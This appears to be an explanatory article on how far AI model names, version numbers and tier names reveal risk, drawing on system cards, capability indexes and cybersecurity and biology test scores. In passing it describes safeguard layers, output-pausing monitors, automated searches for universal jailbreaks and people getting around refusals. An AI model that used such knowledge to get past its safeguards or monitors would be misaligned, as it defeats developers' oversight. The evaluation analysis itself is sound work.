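# Do AI model names and tiers reveal risk? Version numbers, size names, access tiers and disclosure rules

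## What a model's name contains and what risk means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are sold under names such as GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of them could help a person do serious harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, classes all three GPT-5.6 models as high-capability for both cybersecurity risk and biological and chemical risk. Outsiders usually know little about a model beyond its name. They might reasonably want to know what it could help a criminal do, what it could do on its own if it strayed from its instructions, and how far the developer's precautions reduce either danger.

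Developers choose names to sell products and to direct requests to the right computers. A name may still give some information about risk, for instance if the bigger or newer models in a range are usually more capable. How much information it gives depends on the part of the name and on the definition of risk.

### The parts of a name

Take `gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17`. A programmer types this string to reach one particular model through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests. With the details from the developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini*, it comes apart like this:

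| Part | In this example | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI (absent from the string) | – |
| Family | `gpt` | OpenAI |
| Generation number | `5.4` | OpenAI |
| Tier name | `mini` | OpenAI |
| Effort setting | none, low, medium, high or xhigh (absent from the string) | The user, for each request, from OpenAI's menu |
| Snapshot date | `2026-03-17` | OpenAI |

The family name is a brand and identifies very little on its own. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), a study of the models that biomedical papers mention, excluded mentions of just "Claude" or "ChatGPT" because neither name identifies a single model. The tier name ranks a model within its range by size, price or capability. GPT-5.4 `mini` sits between the full GPT-5.4 and the smaller `nano`. It costs $0.75 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), compared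 with $2.50 for the full model and $0.20 for `nano`.

The date identifies a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. Without the date, `gpt-5.4-mini` is an alias, a name that the developer can point to different snapshots over time.

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. It affects risk, but it isn't part of the model's name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that researchers at UC Berkeley built with OpenAI and other laboratories. All three GPT-5.6 models improved strongly as OpenAI raised the effort. A user can therefore make the same model better at hacking by raising the effort.

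OpenAI soon changed its naming scheme. GPT-5.6, which it previewed in June 2026, came in three tiers called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI explained that the number now gives the generation, while the three words name capability tiers that can each advance at their own pace. The tiers soon had different version numbers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI describes Astra as the most intelligent of the four, although Sol and Terra have higher numbers. The snapshot name no longer includes a date either. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists `gpt-5.6-sol` as the snapshot and `gpt-5.6` as an alias for it.

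Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped the dates from its model IDs at a different point, which makes its undated IDs easy to misread. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. This difference can't be seen from the IDs alone. The ID for the same snapshot also varies by seller, so `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` at Anthropic becomes `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's *Models overview* tells programmers who want to know whether a model is an Opus or a Sonnet to check a separate data field called `line` rather than infer the answer from the ID.

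Google adds a word to some model names to show their release status. A stable name such as `gemini-3.5-flash` points to a specific model that usually stays the same, while `gemini-flash-latest` switches to each new release after Google gives two weeks' notice by email.

Names of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often include the number of parameters. A guide by the software company Red Hat breaks the name of IBM's `granite-3.2-8b-instruct` into its brand, version, parameter count (eight billion) and purpose (following instructions). Multiplying the numbers in `Mixtral-8x7B` gives 56 billion parameters, but the model has about 46 billion because its eight components share some of them.

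Model names follow no common standard. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), a study of a site where developers share models, counted 148 naming conventions, and only about 5% of the cases it examined used a version segment.

The closest thing to an official rule is a voluntary guide by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) to a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is in effect an ingredients list. Under the guide, the model's producer chooses the name. The identifier, the version and a hash (a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and that changes if the file changes) should be separate entries, and the version should be listed as "unknown" if the producer doesn't give one. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), says it expects the guide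 to change as the technology does.

### Capability, residual risk and assurance

A model's name refers mostly to a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model uses them to calculate its answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of definitions in regulation, standards and research, identifies the artifact produced by training as one of two main ways to define a model. Two products with the same weights have the same underlying capabilities, whatever their names.

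Customers of a hosted model have no direct access to its weights. The provider also applies safeguards, which are measures that restrict what a deployed model will do. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 describes several layers of them. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Automated filters called classifiers check the output as the model produces it, and in higher-risk cases they can pause the output until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the whole account, and OpenAI reserves some sensitive capabilities for particular users.

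A developer reports its tests, the risks it found and these safeguards in a system card, which some developers call a model card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes the model card format as covering a model's purpose, training data, test metrics, intended use and limitations.

Calling a model "risky" could mean at least three things, and a label might indicate any of them.

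Capability here means what a model can do for someone with full use of its weights. Refusal training complicates this definition because it is a safeguard built into the weights. People do find ways around refusals, so capability includes whatever the model can do once someone gets past them.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and access limits are applied, so it may not match a model's capability. A model that can write working attack code, but has good filters and is available only to twenty vetted companies, may pose less residual risk than a weaker model that anyone can download and alter.

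Assurance is how well anyone has checked a model's capabilities and safeguards. On capability, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but produced no complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". That qualifier concerns assurance because it limits the finding to those conditions. On safeguards, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's restrictions across many situations. It also concedes that no evaluation can represent every product configuration. An untested model may be harmless, but nobody has the evidence to say so.

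*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits any safety claim into two assertions. The first is that someone tested a particular system and found it to have some property. The second, which is easy to forget, is that people are now using that same system. Careful testing establishes only the first, and a model's name doesn't guarantee the second because the same name can later refer to a different system.

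Even an exact model name is a better guide to capability than to residual risk. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a model ID fixed, but it may change the safety classifiers and the software that routes requests. Access can also change while the name stays the same. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned to open the same model to everyone within weeks.

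Developers' own risk levels also need careful reading. When OpenAI treats a model as "High", it is rating the model's capability, and it reports separately on the safeguards meant to reduce the risk.

### When a label is informative

A label is informative if learning it changes a reasonable estimate of the model's risk, and uninformative otherwise, even if it looks technical.

If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being dangerous, given no other information. The developers might call 50 of the models "small" and the other 50 "large".

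| | Dangerous among 50 small | Dangerous among 50 large | Estimate after "small" | Estimate after "large" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Useless label | 10 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Informative label | 2 | 18 | 4% | 36% |

In the top row, the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 20% after seeing the name. In the bottom row, a model with "large" in its name is nine times as likely to be dangerous as one with "small".

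Information theory puts a number on the difference. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The mutual information between danger (D) and the label (L) is the uncertainty before anyone reads the label, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

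I(D; L) = H(D) − H(D | L)

Before the label is known, the uncertainty is H(0.20) = 0.72 bits. With the useless label, both groups still have 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is zero. With the informative label, the small group has H(0.04) = 0.24 bits and the large group has H(0.36) = 0.94 bits. The groups are equal in size, so the average is 0.59 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.72 − 0.59 = 0.13 bits, a little under a fifth of the original uncertainty.

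That is less than most people would guess from comparing 4% with 36%, because the whole gain comes from the small models. Someone who learns that a model is "large" becomes less certain about it than before, since 36% is closer to 50% than 20% is. The formula also gives false alarms and missed dangers equal weight, though they are plainly not equally bad for this subject. It measures how much people learn from a label, and they still have to decide what to do with that information.

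How much a name reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. If every large model costs more than every small one, a reader who has seen the price list learns nothing more from the words "large" and "small".

What a label reveals also depends on what risk means. Suppose the 20 dangerous models are those with dangerous capabilities, and developers concentrate their safeguards on the large models. The safeguards work for 16 of the 18 dangerous large models and for neither of the 2 dangerous small ones. Two models in each group, or 4%, then leave a serious residual risk. We can still learn a lot about capability from the label, but nothing about residual risk. Something like this could happen in practice, since OpenAI says it matched the safeguards on Sol, Terra and Luna to each model's capabilities.

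### Different readers of the same name

Buyers mostly want to know how good, fast and expensive a model is, and tier names indicate this fairly well. Anthropic's comparison page lists models ranging from Claude Fable 5.1, the slowest, at $10 per million input tokens, to Claude Haiku 5.5, among the fastest, starting at $0.10. But a model's price can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 for input and $30 for output, and later cut those prices to $4 and $20. Buyers may even see strong safeguards as a drawback. OpenAI warns that its filters will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly in security research, where attack and defence can look alike at first.

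If someone finds a weakness in one version of a model, a security officer whose company has built that model into its own software has to find out whether the company runs that version. The name "Mini" does not help, and an alias makes it harder. The entries in the G7 guide help because they give the model's exact identifier and version, a hash of its weights, the earlier model the producer derived it from, and the other components of the system. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's computers, so the officer cannot compute the hash and has to trust the one the developer provides.

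Regulators need to know whether a model is capable enough to need special precautions, who can access it, and whether the published tests apply to the version the public is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which refers to a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one unchanging version. A test result can be tied to a specific model only by a snapshot identifier.

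A regulator might still use the tier name to decide which models to test first. In the example of the 100 models, testing only the 50 large ones would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous models with half the work. The other two, named "small", would be released untested.

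## What generation numbers say about risk

Developers set their own rules for numbering models and sometimes abandon them. A higher number suggests a more capable model, so people might reasonably expect GPT-6 to be more dangerous than GPT-5.6, but whether that inference holds depends on why the developer changed the number.

### What prompts a new number

A new number sometimes marks a new training run. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. For years, each new whole-number version of GPT had a far larger pre-training run than the one before.

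Better post-training can also lead to a new number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI made GPT-5 by applying much more post-training to a model smaller than GPT-4.5.

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a new version usually starts from the same base model as the old one. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Adekunle Ajibode and colleagues matched 141 models with a major version number, such as v2, to an earlier or later version from the same owner. In 87% of the pairs, both versions were built from the same base model.

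A product launch can put one number on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that decides which of the two should answer each question. According to OpenAI, the fast model followed GPT-4o, the reasoning model followed o3, and the smallest reasoning model followed GPT-4.1 nano. The "5" therefore replaced several older numbers from two series.

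Marketing also affects which number a model gets. According to Epoch, GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build "GPT-5", and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. If so, OpenAI chose the smaller number after seeing how the model turned out. The number would then be slightly more informative about capability, because the company would be reserving whole numbers for models that impressed it.

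In October 2024, Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the June version. Users started calling it "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" to tell the two apart. Epoch's Josh You uses the nickname in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although Anthropic never sold a model with that number.

### Version numbers in ordinary software

Many software developers follow a convention called semantic versioning. A version has three parts, as in 2.4.1, and each part has a defined meaning:

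- The major number (2) goes up when a change may break other programs that rely on the software.
- The minor number (4) goes up when the developer adds features without breaking those programs.
- The patch number (1) goes up when the developer fixes bugs without breaking them.

A programmer who uses version 2.4.1 can therefore expect 2.5.0 to work and should check carefully before moving to 3.0.0. Developers sometimes misnumber a release, but anyone can show the mistake, because the numbers are meant to indicate compatibility.

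AI developers make no such claim, and their version numbers don't follow the same order. Semantic versioning treats each part as a separate whole number, so 4.20 comes long after 4.3. But xAI released Grok 4.20 in February 2026 and a beta of Grok 4.3 in April, which is in numerical order only if the numbers are decimals.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns researchers not to assume that a new version of a model will behave much like the last one. Its example is GPT-4o, which had three dated versions under one name.

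Ajibode and colleagues counted 524,419 changes to the weight files of 52,227 language models on Hugging Face. Only 3,471 of those models had a version number in their names. If every change counted as a new version, the names would identify about one version in 150. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because some changes may have little effect on a model's behaviour, but the gap is still very large.

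They also tested whether major versions (v1 to v2) involve bigger changes than minor ones (v1.1 to v1.2). The weight files differed in 67% of the major pairs and 48% of the minor pairs. The base model differed in 13% of the major pairs and in none of the minor ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers then sorted the documented changes into nine categories. Six of these, including training data, architecture and performance, showed no significant difference between major and minor versions. They concluded that owners often choose version numbers arbitrarily.

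That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. A major version did make a change of weights more likely. The comparison of documentation covered only 71 major and 40 minor versions, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers also compared weight files by size, which retraining usually leaves unchanged, so they may have missed many weight changes in both major and minor versions.

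Developers disagree about which changes justify a new name. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) describes a model that Meta named `nllb` because it had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Other developers on Hugging Face usually choose a new name when they change the architecture, the model's internal design.

Even if every AI developer adopted semantic versioning, people could learn little about a model's danger from its version number. A model that became much better at hacking but still worked with every existing program would need only a new minor version number.

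### The number and capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI designed it to compare models released years apart, even after newer models have reached the top of the older tests. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The top score among reasoning models has recently risen by about 14 points a year.

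Epoch AI published a table of scores using data from 1 September 2026. It is easy to find large gains with small changes of number, and the reverse:

| From | To | What happened to the number | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 | Restarted at 1 | +13.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Next whole number | +12.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Rose by 0.5 | +11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Stayed the same | +5.9 |
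| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Next whole number | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Fell by 0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Rose by 0.1 | −0.4 |

The largest gain came with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which started a new series at one. Someone who compared only the numbers would have thought it was less advanced than GPT-4o.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the first digit stayed the same, but the gain is nearly as large as the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Part of the gain to GPT-5.5 Pro comes from comparing a standard model with a Pro one. The gain from GPT-5 to the standard GPT-5.5 is 8.7 points, still more than seven months of progress at the recent pace.

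DeepSeek's update is the clearest case of an improvement that the version number doesn't reflect. The August 2026 V4 Pro model scored almost six points higher than the April one, and Epoch's 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap, but their names differ only in a four-digit date. Claude Sonnet 4, in contrast, got a new whole version number even though its gain was too small to distinguish from measurement error.

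The last three differences in the table are each less than a point. Gaps that small mean very little, because scores move slightly when Epoch AI updates the index. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 153.1 in the September table and 154.0 in another edition.

A new whole number in a model's name has sometimes marked a real jump in capability. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the tests that mattered most in each period. On the index, GPT-5 is almost 24 points above the first GPT-4. But most of that gain had arrived under other names before GPT-5's release in August 2025. OpenAI's o3-pro, released two months earlier, was only 2.5 points behind.

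How much GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the measure. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported around the launch that the two models performed similarly on the general intelligence index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead. OpenAI reported a moderate gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, where Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%. None of these results would have let anyone predict that the version number would jump from 5.6 to 6.

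### The number and training compute

The amount of computation used to train a model, or "compute", was once the best explanation for a new GPT number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole number up to GPT-4. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations for pre-training if the pattern had continued.

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor.

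Epoch's explanation is about costs. Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's example, a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a developer could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, and the developer can spend some of the savings on making the model better.

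OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken too long, because post-training needs many experiments and each is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. Competitors were also putting pressure on OpenAI, particularly in coding.

These estimates come from outside the company and cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 overall, once experiments are included. It's also unclear how to count a large model that produces training data for a smaller one.

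Still, if Epoch is right, the generation number stopped tracking compute but continued to track capability. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Capabilities Index after a smaller training run. A reader who took "5" to mean 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated the compute but correctly expected a much better model.

Epoch expected the exception to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it.

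### The number and OpenAI's risk levels

General capability and compute are not the same as danger. OpenAI assigns its models risk levels in particular areas, and Critical is more serious than High. If generation numbers were a good guide to risk, a new number should appear when a model first reaches a new risk level.

| Release | Date | Level reached for the first time | Generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
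| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Rose by 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Next whole number |

ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, had no version number and came out the month before GPT-5. OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model, `gpt-5-thinking`, as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". A regulator who waited for a new whole number before testing would have started after a product at the same level was already in use.

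Even then, users couldn't tell from the name "GPT-5" whether this decision covered the model answering them. OpenAI made it about `gpt-5-thinking`, but ChatGPT's router might have sent their question to the faster `gpt-5-main`.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the hardest case for anyone who judges risk by version number. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, even though its name suggests a small update to a coding product and its general capability score was only about one point higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's. A change like this may not show up in a general score, which averages many skills besides hacking. A small improvement can also be enough to cross the threshold for a higher risk level.

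OpenAI can also assign a level before it has proof. It said it chose High for `gpt-5-thinking` as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The dates in the table are therefore when OpenAI made its decisions, and the underlying abilities may have appeared earlier or later.

Only GPT-6 Astra fits the expected pattern. It had a new whole number, and OpenAI described it as a significant jump in cyber capabilities. Checking only new whole numbers would have caught one of the three changes. Checking every new number, including decimals, would have caught two, but would also have meant checking GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. Three cases from one company are too few to estimate how often either approach would work in future.

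### Order within a family

The number does give a rough order of release within one family. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI released the main models in numerical order, and their scores mostly rose with the numbers:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
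| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 |

The score rose in five of the six steps, and the average rise across all six was less than two points. A reader who knows that GPT-5.3-Codex was classed as High in cybersecurity can reasonably suspect the same of a later flagship, and OpenAI did class all three GPT-5.6 models as High. The generation number is informative about risk in this limited sense.

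Generation numbers are a less reliable guide to risk outside the main line of models. GPT-4.1 has a lower number than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI released it about seven weeks later. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 15 points below GPT-5.5 and well below the original GPT-5. Readers have to consider the number together with the rest of the name, including tier names such as Sol.

Between developers, the comparison breaks down completely. These four models all have the numeral 3:

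| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | April 2025 | 139.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 |

The first and last are almost 31 points apart, which is more than two years of progress at the recent pace. Developers started numbering at different times, and each decides how much improvement justifies a new whole number. A developer can also restart its numbering under a new name. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, while its Muse Spark 1.1, which has a lower number, scored 154.3 in July 2026.

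For the most capable models, the release date is a better guide to capability than the generation number. Epoch AI's trend implies that a model setting a new record on 9 July 2026 would have a 90% chance of scoring between about 160 and 168. That range is about a quarter as wide as the gap between the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Kimi K3, which are both numbered 3. The date is much less useful for smaller models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released later that month, scored 145.2.

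## What size and tier names say about risk

Developers use tier names to rank the models they sell at the same time, and the ranking is usually right. For example, the word "Lite" in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite correctly indicates that the model is far less capable than its release date alone would suggest. Tier names are much less reliable for comparing models released months apart, and a low tier no longer means that a model falls below its developer's threshold for dangerous capabilities.

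### Parameter counts, size words and prices

Developers count parameters in different ways, even though a parameter count seems like the most objective size label. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's components. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, uses only about 13 billion of its 46 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba puts both figures in the name of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active ones. Google uses a third kind of count for Gemma 3n E4B, a model for phones and laptops, where the "E" stands for "effective". The model has about 8 billion parameters but can run in roughly the memory an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model needs.

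A model's total parameter count mostly determines how much memory it needs, and its active count determines how much computation each token takes. Both matter to anyone running a downloaded model on their own hardware, but neither measures how capable the model is. If Epoch AI is right, for example, GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5 and clearly better.

Developers of hosted models often don't disclose parameter counts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists prices for "three model sizes" but gives no parameter counts. Size names can also mislead when the models come from different generations. OpenAI lists Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 50.2 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 46.5 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so anyone who assumed that Pro models always beat Flash models would have ranked these two incorrectly.

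Some tier names don't even make clear which tier is higher. In *Future-Proof Naming*, an essay on how companies name products, Willems guesses that OpenAI ordered Luna, Terra and Sol by the masses of the Moon, Earth and Sun. He first read the names as distances from Earth, which would put Terra at the bottom and Luna in the middle.

Prices at least share a common scale, but the price of a tier can fall by 90% within a few months. GPT-5.6 Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens, more than GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10, half the price of GPT-5.4 nano.

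### One risk level for Sol, Terra and Luna

GPT-5.6 is a good test of tier names because OpenAI designed its three tiers as a set, released them together and published results for all of them. At launch, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Terra cost $2.50 and $15, and Luna cost $1 and $6. OpenAI calls the tiers "durable", meaning each name should keep its place in the range across generations.

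Although all three are High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry, their hacking scores are far apart. The table gives the results that OpenAI published at launch, with GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, for comparison:

| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capture the flag | Solve hacking puzzles | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
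| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |

OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, so they measure capability and not what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

The three models look similar on capture the flag because Sol has almost reached the maximum score. ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws, separates them better. It gives partial credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. On average, Sol completed about 12 steps, Terra between 8 and 9, and Luna about 5. This difference matters to an attacker because the steps Luna tends to miss are mostly the ones that turn a crash into a break-in.

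Luna, the cheapest tier, is still good at hacking. OpenAI built the capture-the-flag set from 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at High in cybersecurity, rarely solved even with a lot of computation. Five months later, Luna solved 85% of them. Choosing puzzles that one model usually failed exaggerates the gap between that model and others, but a score this high would be hard to explain by selection alone.

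OpenAI's biology results are less clear. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether the models had reached High, and set a threshold for each, mostly from the scores of human experts:

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | Sol |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% | Sol |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | 84.1% | Terra |
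| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | Sol |

OpenAI counts Terra's refusals as correct answers in the 84.1% to avoid underestimating a model that can answer but refuses. On the last two tests, the best GPT-5.6 model scored below GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks these tests may be too easy to separate its recent models. It treats all three as High in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies could change this.

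Most scores for Terra and Luna appear only in charts. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi reads them as showing that Terra is similar to GPT-5.5 in biology and that Luna is substantially weaker. Tests of ordinary research skills show a similar gap. On GeneBench Pro, a set of long genomics analyses, Sol scored 28.7%, Terra 23.3% and Luna 10.8%.

Models that share a level can differ this much because the level depends only on whether a model reaches the threshold, not on how far above it the model is. Once a reader knows that a model belongs to GPT-5.6, the names Sol, Terra and Luna add no information about OpenAI's risk level, though they add quite a lot about capability.

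The safeguards differ by tier too. Sol and Terra have a new kind of filter that monitors the model's internal calculations and can pause an answer that seems about to become harmful. Luna uses an updated version of GPT-5.5's filters. For all three, a second model checks flagged conversations. Luna is therefore less capable but has fewer layers of protection, and its name doesn't show whether its remaining risk is lower or higher than Sol's. OpenAI maintains that each set of safeguards reduces risk enough for the model it protects.

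The three models refuse dangerous requests about equally often. Without the filters, Sol responded safely to prompts about severe biological harm 94.3% of the time, Terra 95.0% and Luna 94.6%.

Testing is more uneven across the tiers. The outside groups whose capability tests OpenAI reports (SecureBio, Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and METR) all tested Sol. OpenAI inferred that Terra and Luna are below the Critical level in cybersecurity, because Sol had produced no complete working attack on well-defended software and the other two are weaker on related tests. The inference is reasonable, but most of the independent evidence about "GPT-5.6" covers only Sol, one of its three tiers.

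### The fast line reaches High

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI divided its models by speed. GPT-5.5 came as Thinking, which reasons at length, and Instant, which answers quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that the company treated as High, in both cybersecurity and biology/chemistry.

Until May 2026, the word "Instant" separated OpenAI's models by risk level fairly well. GPT-5.4 Thinking was High in cybersecurity, and no Instant model was. That month the word stopped indicating risk level, although the product looked much the same to its users.

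OpenAI based its cybersecurity decision for GPT-5.5 Instant on tests at xhigh, a much higher effort setting than the low one that users get. At xhigh, Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, so OpenAI gave it the same level, even though Instant scored well below the original GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Instant was still clearly weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking on long tasks. OpenAI tested both in 13 simulated networks, where the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. Thinking succeeded in 12 and Instant in 10, one more than GPT-5.4 Thinking. The networks had little active defence, and a model passed if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the results don't show that either model could reliably attack a well-defended company.

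Testing at xhigh makes sense for a capability rating, because a developer can change the setting without retraining the model. The rating is weaker evidence of what a ChatGPT user could do with Instant in May.

Instant also had weaker built-in refusals in biology. Without automated monitors, it responded safely to OpenAI's hardest artificial test prompts 48% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Monitors raised these figures to 92% and 95%, so Instant depended much more on external protection. In cybersecurity, however, Instant responded safely slightly more often than Thinking did, so a fast model does not always have weak refusals.

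Two months later, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as the first family in which "smaller and faster members" had reached High. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5 Instant, unless OpenAI treats the Instant models as a separate line or considers Instant faster but not smaller.

### Why a tier's meaning moves

Small models improve along with large ones, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers and apply better post-training to a model of the same size. A capability that first appears in a flagship model then arrives in a cheaper tier, often within months.

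OpenAI sold Terra on this basis. GPT-5.5, its flagship in April 2026, was priced at $5 and $30 per million tokens. In July, Terra offered competitive performance at half the price, and it beat GPT-5.5 on all three hacking tests in the table above. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI found Terra close to GPT-5.5 and Luna close to GPT-5.4, the flagship of March 2026.

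OpenAI had already classed both of those flagships as High in cybersecurity. The threshold did not change while the cheaper models improved, so Terra and Luna were always likely to reach it. A regulator who tested only flagships would have tested GPT-5.4 in March but skipped Luna in July, despite its similar hacking ability. Luna could matter more in practice, because at a fifth of Sol's price an attacker could afford to run many more copies.

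A tier's meaning also changes when a developer adds a new tier above it. In July, Sol was OpenAI's flagship. In September, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra above it, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of the month, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* called the newest Sol "mid-range". A rule written in July to require extra testing for "Sol-tier models", then the top of the range, would have missed Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach Critical.

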